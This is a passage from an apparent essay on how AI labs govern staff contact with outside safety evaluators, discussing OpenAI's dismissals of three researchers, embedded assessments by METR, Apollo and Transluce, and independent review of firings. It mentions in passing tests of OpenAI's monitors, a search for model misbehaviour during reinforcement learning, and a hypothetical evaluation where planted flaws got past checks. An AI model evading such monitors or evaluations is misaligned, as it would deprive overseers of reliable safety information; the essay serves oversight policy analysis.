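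The chilling effect may also be limited to some kinds of speech. Staff could keep calling the AI race reckless on X, where they can see others do so safely, but become much slower to answer an evaluator's email. The people who told a journalist in November about the labs' arguments over unreleased models evidently weren't too frightened to talk. But people who fear their managers may feel safer talking anonymously to a reporter than sending a signed message to Compliance.

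### Why a company can't explain everything

OpenAI could end much of this uncertainty by publishing its evidence, but it has some good reasons not to. A public account of someone's misconduct can ruin their career, and they may sue if it is wrong. Describing a leaked document can reveal its contents. Explaining how investigators traced a leak helps future leakers avoid detection, and may expose colleagues who gave evidence in confidence.

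None of these reasons fully explains why a company would refuse to tell a dismissed person the specific grounds. Korbak says he got nothing in writing, and Balesni publicly invited OpenAI to write to the three with any specific concerns. The three already know what they sent and to whom, so a private letter naming the document and the rule would reveal little. Company lawyers may dislike such letters because they become evidence if the person sues, but that is a reason to protect the company rather than anyone's privacy.

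A company can also say more in public without revealing a secret. It could name the rule, describe the kind of information involved and say whether it had warned the person before. Colleagues need that last detail to judge their own risk. OpenAI says each of the three broke its policies more than once. If managers warned them after the first violation, they knew what was forbidden, and colleagues who have had no warning need not worry. But if investigators found all the violations at once by searching old messages, colleagues with similar messages have good reason to worry.

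### Written rules for talking to evaluators

The dismissed researchers asked OpenAI to specify how employees may work with outside safety organisations, and the research leader's memo agreed with their recommendations. For the researcher with the 71, one page would be enough. It would name the evaluator's staff, allow her to discuss test scores but not the planted flaws that got through, and name a person who must answer within a working day when she asks to share anything else.

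Rules written in advance will miss cases, particularly during an emergency. A lab could therefore promise the kind of limited immunity that US pilots get for honest mistakes they report promptly. If Wang reported within minutes, as she describes, that would count strongly in her favour under such a promise. The promise shouldn't cover deliberate leaks, so somebody would still have to judge intent.

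Detailed rules could also make things worse. A cautious legal team might list three permitted topics and forbid the rest, and staff who used to rely on common sense would then say less.

### Approved contacts

In November OpenAI chose a more controlled arrangement. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced on the 16th that staff from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would work inside the company as "embedded assessors". The dismissed researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their case to end its work with METR, but it didn't. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitors. An evaluator doing that work could find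 a drop like the one from 94 to 71 without any employee reporting it.

OpenAI's rules on talking to its staff are tight. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes how they apply to Apollo, which has a team of six inside the company for four months. The team can speak to employees on an approved list. If anyone else gets in touch, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the company's Slack.

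A researcher on a list like this can answer Apollo's questions without wondering whether she is breaking a rule. But someone who isn't on it, such as the contractor who knows about the changed setting, can't speak confidentially, because the company would learn that he had made contact. The list also includes only people the company was content to include. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

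Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. This works fairly well for the 71, because a researcher can point Apollo to the test and Apollo can ask to run it. It works badly for a claim that a manager told somebody not to write the result down, because Apollo can't check that by rerunning a test.

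Transluce explains in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the public would hear nothing about the researcher's model before its release. However, Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it can take disputes there too. A warning could therefore reach the board without passing through her manager, but it would have to get there quickly, since the pilot lasts six weeks and she has three.

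OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part, and it can ask them to remove confidential details from the public report. Transluce takes no payment, will report which requests for access OpenAI refused, and says its access isn't "employee-like". Korbak, who has an obvious grievance, agrees with Transluce about the access. He called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to walk back quietly.

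### Independent review of dismissals

Staff could not judge from written rules or a list of contacts whether a particular dismissal was fair. A reviewer from outside management could read the whole file in confidence and publish a short conclusion. Staff would then not have to rely only on the company's judgment, and the confidential information would stay secret.

The reviewer's conclusion is informative only if the reviewer might have decided otherwise. In the earlier example, an unexplained dismissal raised the researcher's suspicion that her lab punishes dissent from 20 to 43 percent. Suppose the reviewer would find such a dismissal justified 90 percent of the time in a lab that tolerates dissent, but only 30 percent of the time in a lab that punishes it. A finding that the dismissal was justified would then return her suspicion to 20 percent, and speaking up would again be worth 5. If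 she thinks the reviewer approves every dismissal, her suspicion stays at 43 percent.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could commission such reviews, and the dismissed researchers addressed their letter to it. But its members sit on the board of the foundation behind the company, and Balesni says he discussed some of his disputed work with board members, so they might be witnesses in his case. A retired judge whom the company and its staff had chosen together before any dispute would be easier to believe.

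A review takes weeks and may not get anyone's job back. A lab might also fear that the file would end up in a lawsuit, or that a reviewer who knows little about AI would misjudge what was sensitive. It could address the second fear by letting the reviewer consult an engineer with clearance. The reviewer would also need to see how the lab had treated other people who shared similar material. In Aschenbrenner's case, this comparison would have tested his claim that sending such documents to outside researchers was normal practice.
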